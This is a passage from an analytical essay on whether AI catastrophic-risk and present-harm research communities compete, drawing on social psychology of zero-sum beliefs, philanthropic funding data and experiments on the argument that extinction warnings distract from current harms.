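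The grids don't show whether the boys wanted to raise their own group or lower the other one, since both motives favour a bigger lead. Brewer and Silver (1978) raised this question in *Ingroup bias as a function of task characteristics* and noted that Tajfel's method could help answer it. Psychologists commonly cite their experiment together with Tajfel's as evidence that people will accept less for their own group to finish further ahead. In a later review, *The Psychology of Prejudice*, Brewer concluded that much discrimination between groups comes from favouring one's own group and not from direct hostility to the other. A present-harm researcher who always recommends colleagues for a government panel may therefore be acting out of loyalty to their own field, with nothing against the people who miss out.

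The boys' groups were also meaningless, and nobody had attacked anybody. Real conflict probably strengthens the effect of group membership. Tajfel and Turner (1979) thought that as a conflict between groups intensifies, people in them become more likely to treat one another as group members instead of as individuals. They cite the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who easily broke up new friendships between boys by placing the friends in opposing groups. If they are right, two researchers who would have got on well in 2016 might later have treated each other mainly as representatives of a camp.

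### Refusing help, attacking and walking away

Most people who feel threatened by a peer can do something milder than attack, such as refuse a favour. Burleigh and Meegan's study of lending lecture notes measured such refusals. The table gives the average willingness to share in their second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7, for six groups of 30 people.

| | Classmate just ahead | Classmate's standing unknown | Classmate far behind |
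|---|---|---|---|
| Graded on a curve | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| No curve | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

With a curve, only the top ten students could get the 90% needed for a scholarship. The participant was in 12th place and the close rival in 11th. Refusing to share notes was selfish but sensible, because they might have helped the rival into the top ten.

The participants graded without a curve are the ones who matter for the crab-bucket pattern, because sharing the notes could not lower their own grades. They read that the classmate was one percentage point ahead of them and might get the higher grade with the notes. If people pull down close peers to protect their self-regard, this should have made participants reluctant. But they were very willing to share, and the differences between the three averages were not statistically significant.

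That is only moderately strong evidence against the pattern. It is easy to say one would lend notes, and adults answering an online survey may care less about an imaginary exam than about their own careers. The players in Tesser and Smith's game, by contrast, had the chance to outdo real friends.

Burleigh and Meegan also describe their 2013 field study, in which students evaluated a scheme for handing out bonus marks more or less at random. Students liked it much less when the description stressed that a classmate might get ahead of them than when it said a classmate might catch up. Those with higher standing opposed it more often. The students were objecting to someone else getting a benefit, which is closer to pulling a peer down than withholding notes is.

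Evidence of actual harm comes mainly from research on offices. According to Davidai and Tepper, people who see success at work as zero-sum are less willing to help colleagues and more willing to undermine them, for example by speaking ill of them, spreading rumours or delaying work to slow them down. The belief also makes people less willing to help others succeed on their own, but no less willing to give help that keeps others dependent on them. In experiments on status, persuading people that one person's rise means another's fall made them more willing to use dominance and aggression, but not more willing to pursue status in socially acceptable ways. This is some of the best evidence that a belief in scarcity can push people to attack others rather than work harder, although people who use aggression to rise in status hope to gain by it.

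Many people who expect a zero-sum contest would rather stay out of it. Davidai, White and Gregorich (2022), in *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations*, point out that earlier research overlooked this response because it assumed people must take part in such contests. A present-harm researcher who thinks a foundation has only enough money for one community might apply to a different foundation. Choices like this don't make the news, so anyone who judges the two communities by their public quarrels will overestimate how often a belief in scarcity leads to an attack.

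People can leave each other worse off without having crab-bucket motives. *The Psychology of Negative Sum Competition in Strategic Interactions* describes a two-player game in which both players keep everything they started with if neither makes a harmful move. If both make such moves repeatedly, they enter a "loss spiral", in which even the supposed winner is likely to lose. Yet each player may be trying to win, or retaliating in the hope that the other will stop. Two research communities could damage each other's reputations in the same way, so even if neither gained from the quarrel, that would not prove that they attacked out of resentment.

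### Whether the belief or the hostility comes first

Many studies link zero-sum beliefs with hostility, but most only show that the same people tend to have both. In *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021), Andrews-Fearon and colleagues cite research in which men who saw status between the sexes as zero-sum were more likely to oppose fair workplace policies for women. The belief might have caused the opposition, or men who already disliked the policies might have adopted the belief as a respectable reason to oppose them.

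Davidai and Tepper note that researchers have mostly treated prejudice as a consequence of zero-sum beliefs. They propose testing this second possibility, that people adopt the beliefs to justify prejudices and plans they already have. For example, they suggest studying whether people judge opposition to immigration more kindly when the speaker is worried about jobs rather than personal safety. If so, people could be talking about scarcity because it is more acceptable than expressing open dislike. The equivalent among AI researchers would be someone who thinks the other field is bogus but complains about its budget because that sounds more collegial.

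Some evidence suggests that politics also shapes zero-sum beliefs. Davidai and a colleague found that American liberals and conservatives see different issues as zero-sum. Conservatives tend to see an issue as zero-sum when they feel the status quo is under threat, and liberals when something threatens their ability to change it.

Davidai and Tepper cite experiments in which zero-sum beliefs about the workplace made people less willing to help. They also describe an effect in the other direction, in which negotiators were more likely to assume that one side's gain was the other's loss when they expected a competitive opponent rather than a warm and cooperative one. Together, these findings suggest a loop in which one side's attack makes the other feel threatened, the threat makes it see the contest as more zero-sum, and that belief makes it more willing to attack in return. Each link is plausible,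 but the experiments measured different outcomes and tested the links separately, mostly on people with no long history of conflict.

A third factor, such as a real shortage of money, could also produce both the belief and the hostility, by making people distrust one another and believe, correctly, that there isn't enough to go round. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences*, surveyed 20,400 US residents and traced zero-sum thinking partly to their own and their ancestors' experiences. People who thought this way were more likely to favour tighter limits on immigration, but also redistribution and affirmative action. Zero-sum thinking can therefore go with shutting some people out and with helping others, so knowing that a researcher thinks this way would not reveal whom they want to hold back.

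On this evidence, zero-sum beliefs probably make people somewhat less generous to rivals, and conflict probably strengthens those beliefs. Neither finding shows that a mistaken belief can start a feud between two professions.

### What the pattern predicts for rival research communities

If the crab-bucket pattern applies to research communities, each side should attack the other more often after its rival wins a large grant, a run of front pages or an invitation to a summit, even if the attackers' own side has also had a good year. Roberts and Davidai's results suggest that the reaction will be weaker in a community that feels secure. However, ordinary competitors also respond to a rival's success. So do people with principled objections, because a movement they consider harmful can do more damage once it has money and access to ministers. A fairer test would use gains that bring prestige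 but little power, such as a scientific prize. People who resent the other side's success should react to those gains too, while critics worried about harmful policies have much less reason to.

If this pattern holds, hostility should also be greatest between close peers. Burleigh and Meegan cite research showing that people ranked third and fourth behave more competitively towards each other than people ranked 73rd and 74th, so closeness should matter most near the top of a field. A computer scientist who studies biased algorithms would then resent a computer scientist who works on alignment more than they resent a company lobbyist, even if the lobbyist does far more to block laws against bias. Tesser's and Tajfel's theories predict different targets. If threatened self-regard drives the attacks, as Tesser's theory suggests, people should be just as hard on close rivals in their own community.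 If group loyalty drives them, as Tajfel's suggests, people should spare those rivals and attack the other camp, including members whose work has little in common with theirs.

Finally, attacks should continue even after it becomes clear that they move no money or coverage to the attacker's side. Someone who attacks because they mistakenly believe that the total amount of money and coverage is fixed should stop on learning that their side gains nothing. The most telling cases would be those in which attackers harm their own interests, for example by opposing a regulation they would otherwise want because the other community proposed it.

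Even so, a critic who persists without benefiting doesn't necessarily fit the pattern, because honest criticism often brings the critic nothing either. A scientist who spends a month correcting a bad paper, for example, doesn't receive its author's grant. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to see what makes the criticism stop. A principled critic should relent when the other side corrects its claims or changes its conduct, even if it remains successful. A correction should make little difference to a resentful critic while the rival is still getting ahead.

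## Whether one side's grants cost the other

Money is the easiest of the disputed resources to check, because many funders publish their grants. If grants to catastrophic-risk researchers were reducing grants to present-harm researchers, both groups would be drawing on the same donors, and one group's funding would tend to fall in years when the other's rose.

### Who pays for catastrophic-risk research

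The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

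The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for small grants, lists figures for 13 funders and was last updated on 1 November. The totals in the table are sums of those figures.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own plans |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a web page since removed |
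| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Its stated maximum, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mixed |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

These totals are rough. Manifund warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Large grants often cover several years, so commitments have probably risen faster than spending. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

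The growth itself is still clear from Coefficient's own figures and from those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025 and $63.13 million in its main 2026 round.

### Who pays for work on present harms

Present-harm funding is harder to add up. *Closing the Gap*, by the commentator bradleclerc, describes a long period in which universities, government agencies and progressive foundations each gave fairly small amounts to many institutions. In October 2025, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, named the others as the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and Siegel Family Endowment. Each partner makes its own grants,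 and the coalition also has a pooled fund.

The pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and DAIR, Gebru's institute. Another $3 million went to a project to give communities a say in how AI develops. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September.

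MacArthur has also made $10 million in grants of its own to support the coalition's aims. The largest are $2 million each to AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics (MacArthur Foundation, *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*).

Comparing Humanity AI's $500 million with Manifund's totals doesn't show which side has more money. Humanity AI's five areas are democracy, education, culture, work and security, so some of the money will go to artists and schools. One of the first ten grantees, Kinfolk Tech, uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. But the $500 million also leaves out whatever universities, governments and other foundations spend on present harms.

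bradleclerc also compares different time periods, calling Humanity AI's five-year pledge of $500 million about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety. Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed in 2025 and about a tenth of what it expects to commit in 2026. The gap is wider between single grants, since Resolution's was 320 times the size of DAIR's from the pooled fund.

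### Different donors with different alternatives

None of Humanity AI's ten founding partners has an entry in Manifund's bulletin. The largest known funders of the two kinds of work are therefore different institutions, with different interests. This matters because the cost of a grant to the other community depends on where the money would otherwise have gone:

loss to the other community = grant × fraction it would otherwise have received

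For most of these grants the fraction is probably tiny. Coefficient also funds global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, and by default it donates its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Its alignment grants therefore compete mainly with grants for malaria nets and farm animal welfare, and hardly at all with grants for audits of biased software. Similarly, if the Mellon Foundation stopped funding work on AI, the money would be more likely to go to a museum than to an alignment lab.

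Even a tiny fraction of Coefficient's $1 billion could still matter to a small field. If present-harm researchers would otherwise have received 1% of it, they have lost $10 million, more than the pooled fund's first $8 million in grants. Nobody knows the true fraction, but it could easily be 0.1% or less, given how little interest Coefficient has shown in funding such work.

Catastrophic-risk funding has clearly grown, and present-harm funding probably has too. Some of Humanity AI's $500 million may replace grants its partners would have made anyway. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, was already supporting DAIR, and its page lists an $800,000 grant for 2025. Still, a new pooled fund and a five-year pledge make it unlikely that catastrophic-risk donors have depleted funding for present-harm research, even if present-harm researchers' share of the money has shrunk.

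Both sides' budgets have grown, but each might have grown more without the other. One possible reason is that donors prefer neglected causes. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because that cause is less neglected than others. By the same logic, Humanity AI's $500 million gives Coefficient one more reason to leave present harms to other funders. A traditional foundation could likewise decide that technology billionaires already give enough to work on AI.

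The influence could also be positive, since years of warnings about catastrophe may have helped persuade foundations that AI deserved their attention. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), the coalition of foundations had a different stated aim, which was to reduce wealthy developers' control over the technology.

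A sharp fall in the value of AI companies would offer a better test, because it should hit donors to catastrophic-risk work harder. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. If their giving collapsed and present-harm groups received no more than before, that would be good evidence that the two sides have separate budgets. But a crash that severe might also shrink the endowments of Ford and Mellon, which would make the result harder to interpret.

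The most direct evidence of a loss would be a funder closing a programme on discrimination to pay for alignment research, or the reverse. The transfers in Manifund's bulletin are different. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, for example, it set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other long-term projects, and about $0.9 million to start a successor. Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. In both cases the money stayed in or near catastrophic-risk work.

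### Krakovna's two pies

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued against a trade-off long before these sums existed. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, funding or talent, and thought there was a real conflict only over media attention.

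Krakovna argued that donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk cared specifically about advanced AI and were unlikely to fund work unrelated to it, so their grants took no money away from work on current problems. Krakovna compared the two pools of funding to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

This still describes where the money comes from. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, has the same interests, and the foundations that have since pledged the most to work on present harms are not among the usual donors to AI safety. The amounts have changed, however. In 2018 a present-harm researcher could regard catastrophic-risk research as a small, eccentric field with a few rich donors. The field now has a donor that can commit $352 million in a month.

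Krakovna's example also points to an exception. The Future of Life Institute's first grant programme had spent some of its money on current issues, including AI's economic and legal effects. Krakovna rightly took this as a sign of generosity between the fields. But when one programme funds both, an extra grant for one leaves less for the other unless the budget grows.

### Funders that support both

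The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a good place to look for such a trade-off because it publishes its decisions in detail. Since 2024 it has had separate groups of evaluators, called Recommenders, for "fairness" and "freedom" alongside its main group. Each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with additional money, and the donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The 2025 figures below come from SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and the 2026 figures from Manifund.

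| Evaluators | 2025 plan | 2025 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12M | $14.97M | $13.49M |
| Freedom | $2–4M | $13.99M | $31.22M |
| Fairness | $2–4M | $1.80M | $8.02M |
| Average of all evaluators | none | $3.58M | $10.40M |
| Total | $10–20M | $34.33M | $63.13M |

In 2025 the fund recommended far more money than it had planned, yet the fairness group's part fell below its planned minimum. Because the total grew, this shortfall does not prove that the budget was fixed, though a present-harm researcher might see it that way. The process directed the extra money elsewhere, and more money alone would not have fixed the shortfall, because the obstacle was how the donor and the evaluators valued the applicants.

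In 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to the round, the total funding shared by the groups grew. The fairness group, which is the closest to present harms, more than quadrupled its recommendations, and its share of the total rose from 5% to 13%. The main group's recommendations fell slightly.

These figures are only a rough guide to spending on present harms. The largest sum from the fairness evaluators in 2025, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is better known for work on advanced AI. Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, which is more clearly focused on present harms, received $170,000, about 0.5% of the round.

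The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may become a more important shared funder. Its AI resilience programme covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so work on catastrophic and present dangers competes for money within one programme. According to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it has also completed a first $50 million of grants, including $40.5 million to 208 local community organisations, and has committed another $50 million for 2026. Most of that money does not fund research on AI's harms. Manifund reports that by November the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants, so outsiders can't yet tell how it divides the programme's money.

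### Calls and jobs with a limited number of places

The budget for a single call for proposals is much closer to fixed than the total funding for a field. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on the interpretability, control, robustness and assurance of AI systems. Its second cycle offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year. A team studying discriminatory hiring software would not have much chance of an award unless it presented its work as a problem of robustness or assurance.

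Once a government has set an agency's budget for the year, money the agency spends on one call for research proposals isn't available for another. But funding catastrophic-risk research doesn't necessarily take money from present-harm research, since the agency might otherwise have spent it on an unrelated field such as chemistry. Outside funders can also add to the money available for a call. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, has backing from Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others.

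Competition for grants is often fiercest between people on the same side. *Announcing the new Ecosystem grantee partners* reports that the European AI & Society Fund, which supports groups working on AI's social effects, received 159 applications for seven grants of up to €30,000, a success rate of about 4%. On the catastrophic-risk side, grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications, a rate of about 6%. Unsuccessful applicants to either funder lost to colleagues with similar concerns. If scarcity alone produced hostility, the worst feuds should occur within the two communities rather than between them.

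Jobs are rival because only one person can fill each post. For example, Schmidt Sciences is offering up to three fellowships for 2027 at $160,000 each and lists alignment and interpretability among its priorities. Each fellowship that goes to an alignment researcher leaves one fewer for everyone else. The same limit applies to a university department with one vacant professorship, or a manager at an AI company who can hire ten people.

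Inside AI companies, however, the two communities may not compete much. bradleclerc notes that safety researchers often end up working for the companies they study, whereas ethics researchers are more likely to oppose them. Competition is more plausible in universities, where grants can pay for additional researchers but create posts only in subjects that donors like. A department can therefore grow without hiring anyone to study bias.

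### People are scarcer than money

In 2018 Krakovna thought the "brain drain" into work on advanced AI was negligible because the field was very small and attracted different people. People motivated by social justice were more likely to study algorithmic bias, while those motivated by the long-term future were more likely to study superintelligence.

The difference in motives probably still holds, but the field is no longer very small. Coefficient now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries to compete for talent. It is also short of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year. When money grows faster than the supply of qualified people, employers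 have to bid against one another for them.

Present-harm organisations would struggle to match catastrophic-risk salaries. SFF's operating company has advertised two engineering jobs, each paying $250,000 to $350,000 a year. One of Humanity AI's $500,000 grants would pay for two such engineers for a year at the bottom of that range, with nothing left over. A catastrophic-risk donor can therefore raise a present-harm group's costs without affecting its income, but only for staff willing to work for either side.

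The recruitment drives mostly target people who don't already work on present harms. Coefficient wants employees of the leading AI companies to start new organisations, and it gave $10 million towards an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. BlueDot has made 1,276 grants, worth a total of $9.15 million, to people and projects in AI safety and biosecurity. It also offers up to $200,000 to people switching careers. Any effect on present-harm research is more likely to appear among newcomers than among people already in the field. For example, a computer science graduate who would once have considered joining a small group studying bias might take a better-paid job in alignment instead, and the group would not know it had lost a potential recruit.

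An organisation can lose senior staff to a rival funder without starting a feud, at least when the two share most of their aims. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease. In July 2026 it also gained Michael Belinsky, who had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and by November Schmidt had named no successor. Yet Berger told Smith that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation try to be collegial and share notes.

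### What unequal money can do without taking any

Critics can object to catastrophic-risk funding without believing that the total amount of funding is fixed. For example, Gebru's complaint about effective altruism's influence on the research agenda could be justified even if present-harm researchers had never lost any funding.

A few donors have exceptional influence over catastrophic-risk research. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total, by Manifund's figures. The second figure understates Moskovitz's role, because he also provided $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 recommendations. Coefficient has been bringing in other donors, who gave more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Many of the newest donors are likely to be people made rich by AI. Smith reports an estimate that stock market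 listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and Anthropic has since gone public.

Concentrated funding can shape a field through ordinary choices. Students pick subjects in which they expect to find jobs, and researchers describe their work in terms that donors recognise. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's scheme for founding new AI safety organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A donor is entitled to set such a rule, but when that donor supplies half the money, the rule strongly influences what counts as AI safety.

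bradleclerc gives the example of a researcher who wants to find out how language models encode racial bias by examining their internal workings. The method comes from AI safety and the problem from AI ethics. bradleclerc argues that safety funders would find the proposal too concerned with justice, while social funders would find it too technical to judge. Humanity AI's open call illustrates the second half of the argument. It asks for community-led projects in education, work or the arts, which is an awkward fit for a laboratory study of a model's internals. The claim that hardly anyone would pay for such work goes too far, since SFF supports both a responsible AI lab and technical safety research. Still, two separate pies can leave a gap between them, and the same separation that protects each community from losing money to the other gives both less reason to work together.

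Berger's defence is that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters and no market behind them. That is a good justification for Coefficient's early grants, when almost nobody else would pay for research on catastrophic risk. It is less convincing for a funder that now spends $1 billion a year on a field and helps decide which organisations in it exist. Funding totals can't show whether this spending has drawn researchers away from present harms. That would take evidence of what researchers worked on before the money arrived and what they would have chosen without it.

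bradleclerc also suggests that attacking the other side helps researchers raise money, because each side's donors already distrust the other's priorities. This is a guess about incentives, but it doesn't require a fixed pie either. A present-harm researcher could win a grant from MacArthur by criticising alignment research while Coefficient's budget stayed exactly what it was, and the crab-bucket pattern would not apply.

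## Press coverage and public concern

In her 2018 essay, Krakovna saw no real conflict between the two communities over money or talent, but she did see one over media attention. The distraction argument, which critics still use, is mainly about media attention. In 2025 two widely discussed publications, the scenario "AI 2027" and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented superintelligence as an imminent threat. In response, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cited Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for the view that talk of a superintelligent takeover distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

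"Distraction" can mean that people worry less about present harms, that the press covers them less, or that governments do less about them. Critics could be wrong about public worry but still be right about press coverage and government action.

### The argument premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces, without setting out its steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it like this:

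1. Talk of existential risk from AI (by which they mainly mean human extinction) has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate on laws about AI that may exist in the future.
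2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk does distract from those harms.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and so has an interest in the argument failing. The other six, however, work at universities and a military academy.

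For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues examine whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and that the resulting boom made more people worry about catastrophe.

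They agree that executives are prominent in the debate, but so are academics, politicians and campaigners, many of whom signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, even though they usually played down the dangers of their industries. Wealth and existing power therefore explain the influence of AI executives better than talk of extinction does.

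Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Stressing catastrophe would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, since it might frighten governments into regulating more. The critics' case is further weakened because Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, evidently used the distraction argument himself when he said that current issues deserved full attention.

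As for political leaders, Swoboda and colleagues reply that they have kept acting on current harms such as deepfakes.

They reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and interest in one danger of AI can increase interest in others. They concede that some distraction is possible, for example if a company talks only about systems that don't exist yet while playing down the harm its products already do. Priorities can also conflict. Someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their time removing prejudice from training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI might consider ineffective.

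### A better version of the argument

These objections work well against the idea that talk of extinction is a corporate trick, but less well against the simpler complaint that stories about extinction take up space in the press, which isn't among the four effects. The reconstruction's first premise also requires all four effects, so refuting one defeats it, even though any one of them might distract people by itself. Much of the evidence against the argument shows only that present harms still get attention, which few critics would deny.

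A critic could argue instead that news outlets have limited space for AI, and that editors often prefer stories about extinction to stories about a flawed hiring algorithm because extinction is more dramatic. Present harms would then get less coverage than they would without the extinction stories. This version doesn't require anyone to be cynical, and it could be true even while coverage of present harms is growing. Its weakest step is the assumption that some of the space given to extinction would otherwise go to present harms.

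### Grunewald's check in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a check by Erich Grunewald for evidence that attention to extinction hadn't hurt other concerns. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the catastrophic-risk side, had noticed people confidently asserting or denying the distraction argument without looking at any data. In late 2023, about half a year after the first wave of extinction headlines, he examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and parallels with environmentalism.

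Grunewald analysed searches in the most detail, using data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The topics included algorithmic bias and several well-known present-harm researchers and organisations. Ten of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Two were positive, for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and two were negative, for copyright and "AI ethics".

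After existential risk became news, searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series normally varies), and searches for copyright rose by 1.3. Yet the model's negative results suggested that interest in existential risk had slightly reduced interest in both topics. If that is correct, interest in both still grew, but more slowly than it otherwise would have.

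It may well be wrong. The model assumes that no unmeasured factor affected both interest in existential risk and interest in the other topics, and Grunewald admitted that this was unrealistic. Copyright is also a far wider subject than AI. The positive results are no more reliable, because somebody who searched for Bender in mid-2023 may have read Bender's criticism of the extinction warnings without learning anything about labour abuses. The same is true of new Twitter followers. Grants take months to arrange, so late 2023 was too early to see much effect on them. The check does make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms unlikely.

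### Three experiments with headlines

Experiments are a better way to find out whether warnings of catastrophe change what people worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, each of whom took part in only one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

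Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

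The table shows the main effects of reading the catastrophe headlines. A positive number means that the headlines raised the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
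| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
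| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P values correct for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and even if none of the effects were real, three or four tests would probably produce P values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on ratings of present harms are also positive, whereas those ratings should have fallen if worrying more about one risk meant worrying less about others. Only one of the six is still significant after the adjustment, so the headlines probably had little effect on concern about present harms, and may have raised it slightly.

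The exception came in Study 2, where the catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as critics would have predicted. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. A biased hiring program may well seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Study 3 didn't replicate the result. Its estimate of +0.11, with a P value of 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but doesn't rule out a small one.

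The question about impact may also have been a poor measure. Participants in Study 3 reasonably thought present harms more likely than catastrophe, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if the catastrophe is human extinction, and suggests that some people were expressing a general level of concern.

In response to the paper, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, publicly admitted he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his position more than a year earlier.

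The experiments mostly don't test the stronger version of the critics' argument, which is that catastrophe headlines replace headlines about present harms because editors have to choose between stories. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas real readers see such stories for years. Participants could also rate every danger a ten, so rating one highly didn't require rating another lower. Testing the argument would require comparing people who read one kind of headline with people who read the other, which the main published results don't do.

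### Limited space and limited worry

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that every place where a society discusses its problems has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has a limited number of columns, a news programme a limited number of minutes and a legislature a limited number of hearings. Different problems compete for this space, and so do different descriptions of the same problem. The two AI communities could be competing in both ways, since an editor might regard bias and extinction as separate stories or as rival accounts of what is wrong with AI.

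Agenda-setting is the theory that news coverage influences which issues people consider important. In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), Jian-Hua Zhu proposed that this process is zero-sum, because people can follow only a few issues at once and a new one has to push out an old one. An analysis of American news and polls on the budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession of the early 1990s supported this proposal. However, polls of this kind usually ask people to name the country's most important problem. If more people name the war, fewer will name the deficit, even if everyone is as worried about it as before.

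Some psychologists have suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, an idea known as the "finite pool of worry". The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of this idea because it gave people a major new worry within weeks. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Sisco and colleagues (2023), including Elke Weber, who had done much to popularise the idea, found that the pandemic reduced attention to climate change but not worry about it.

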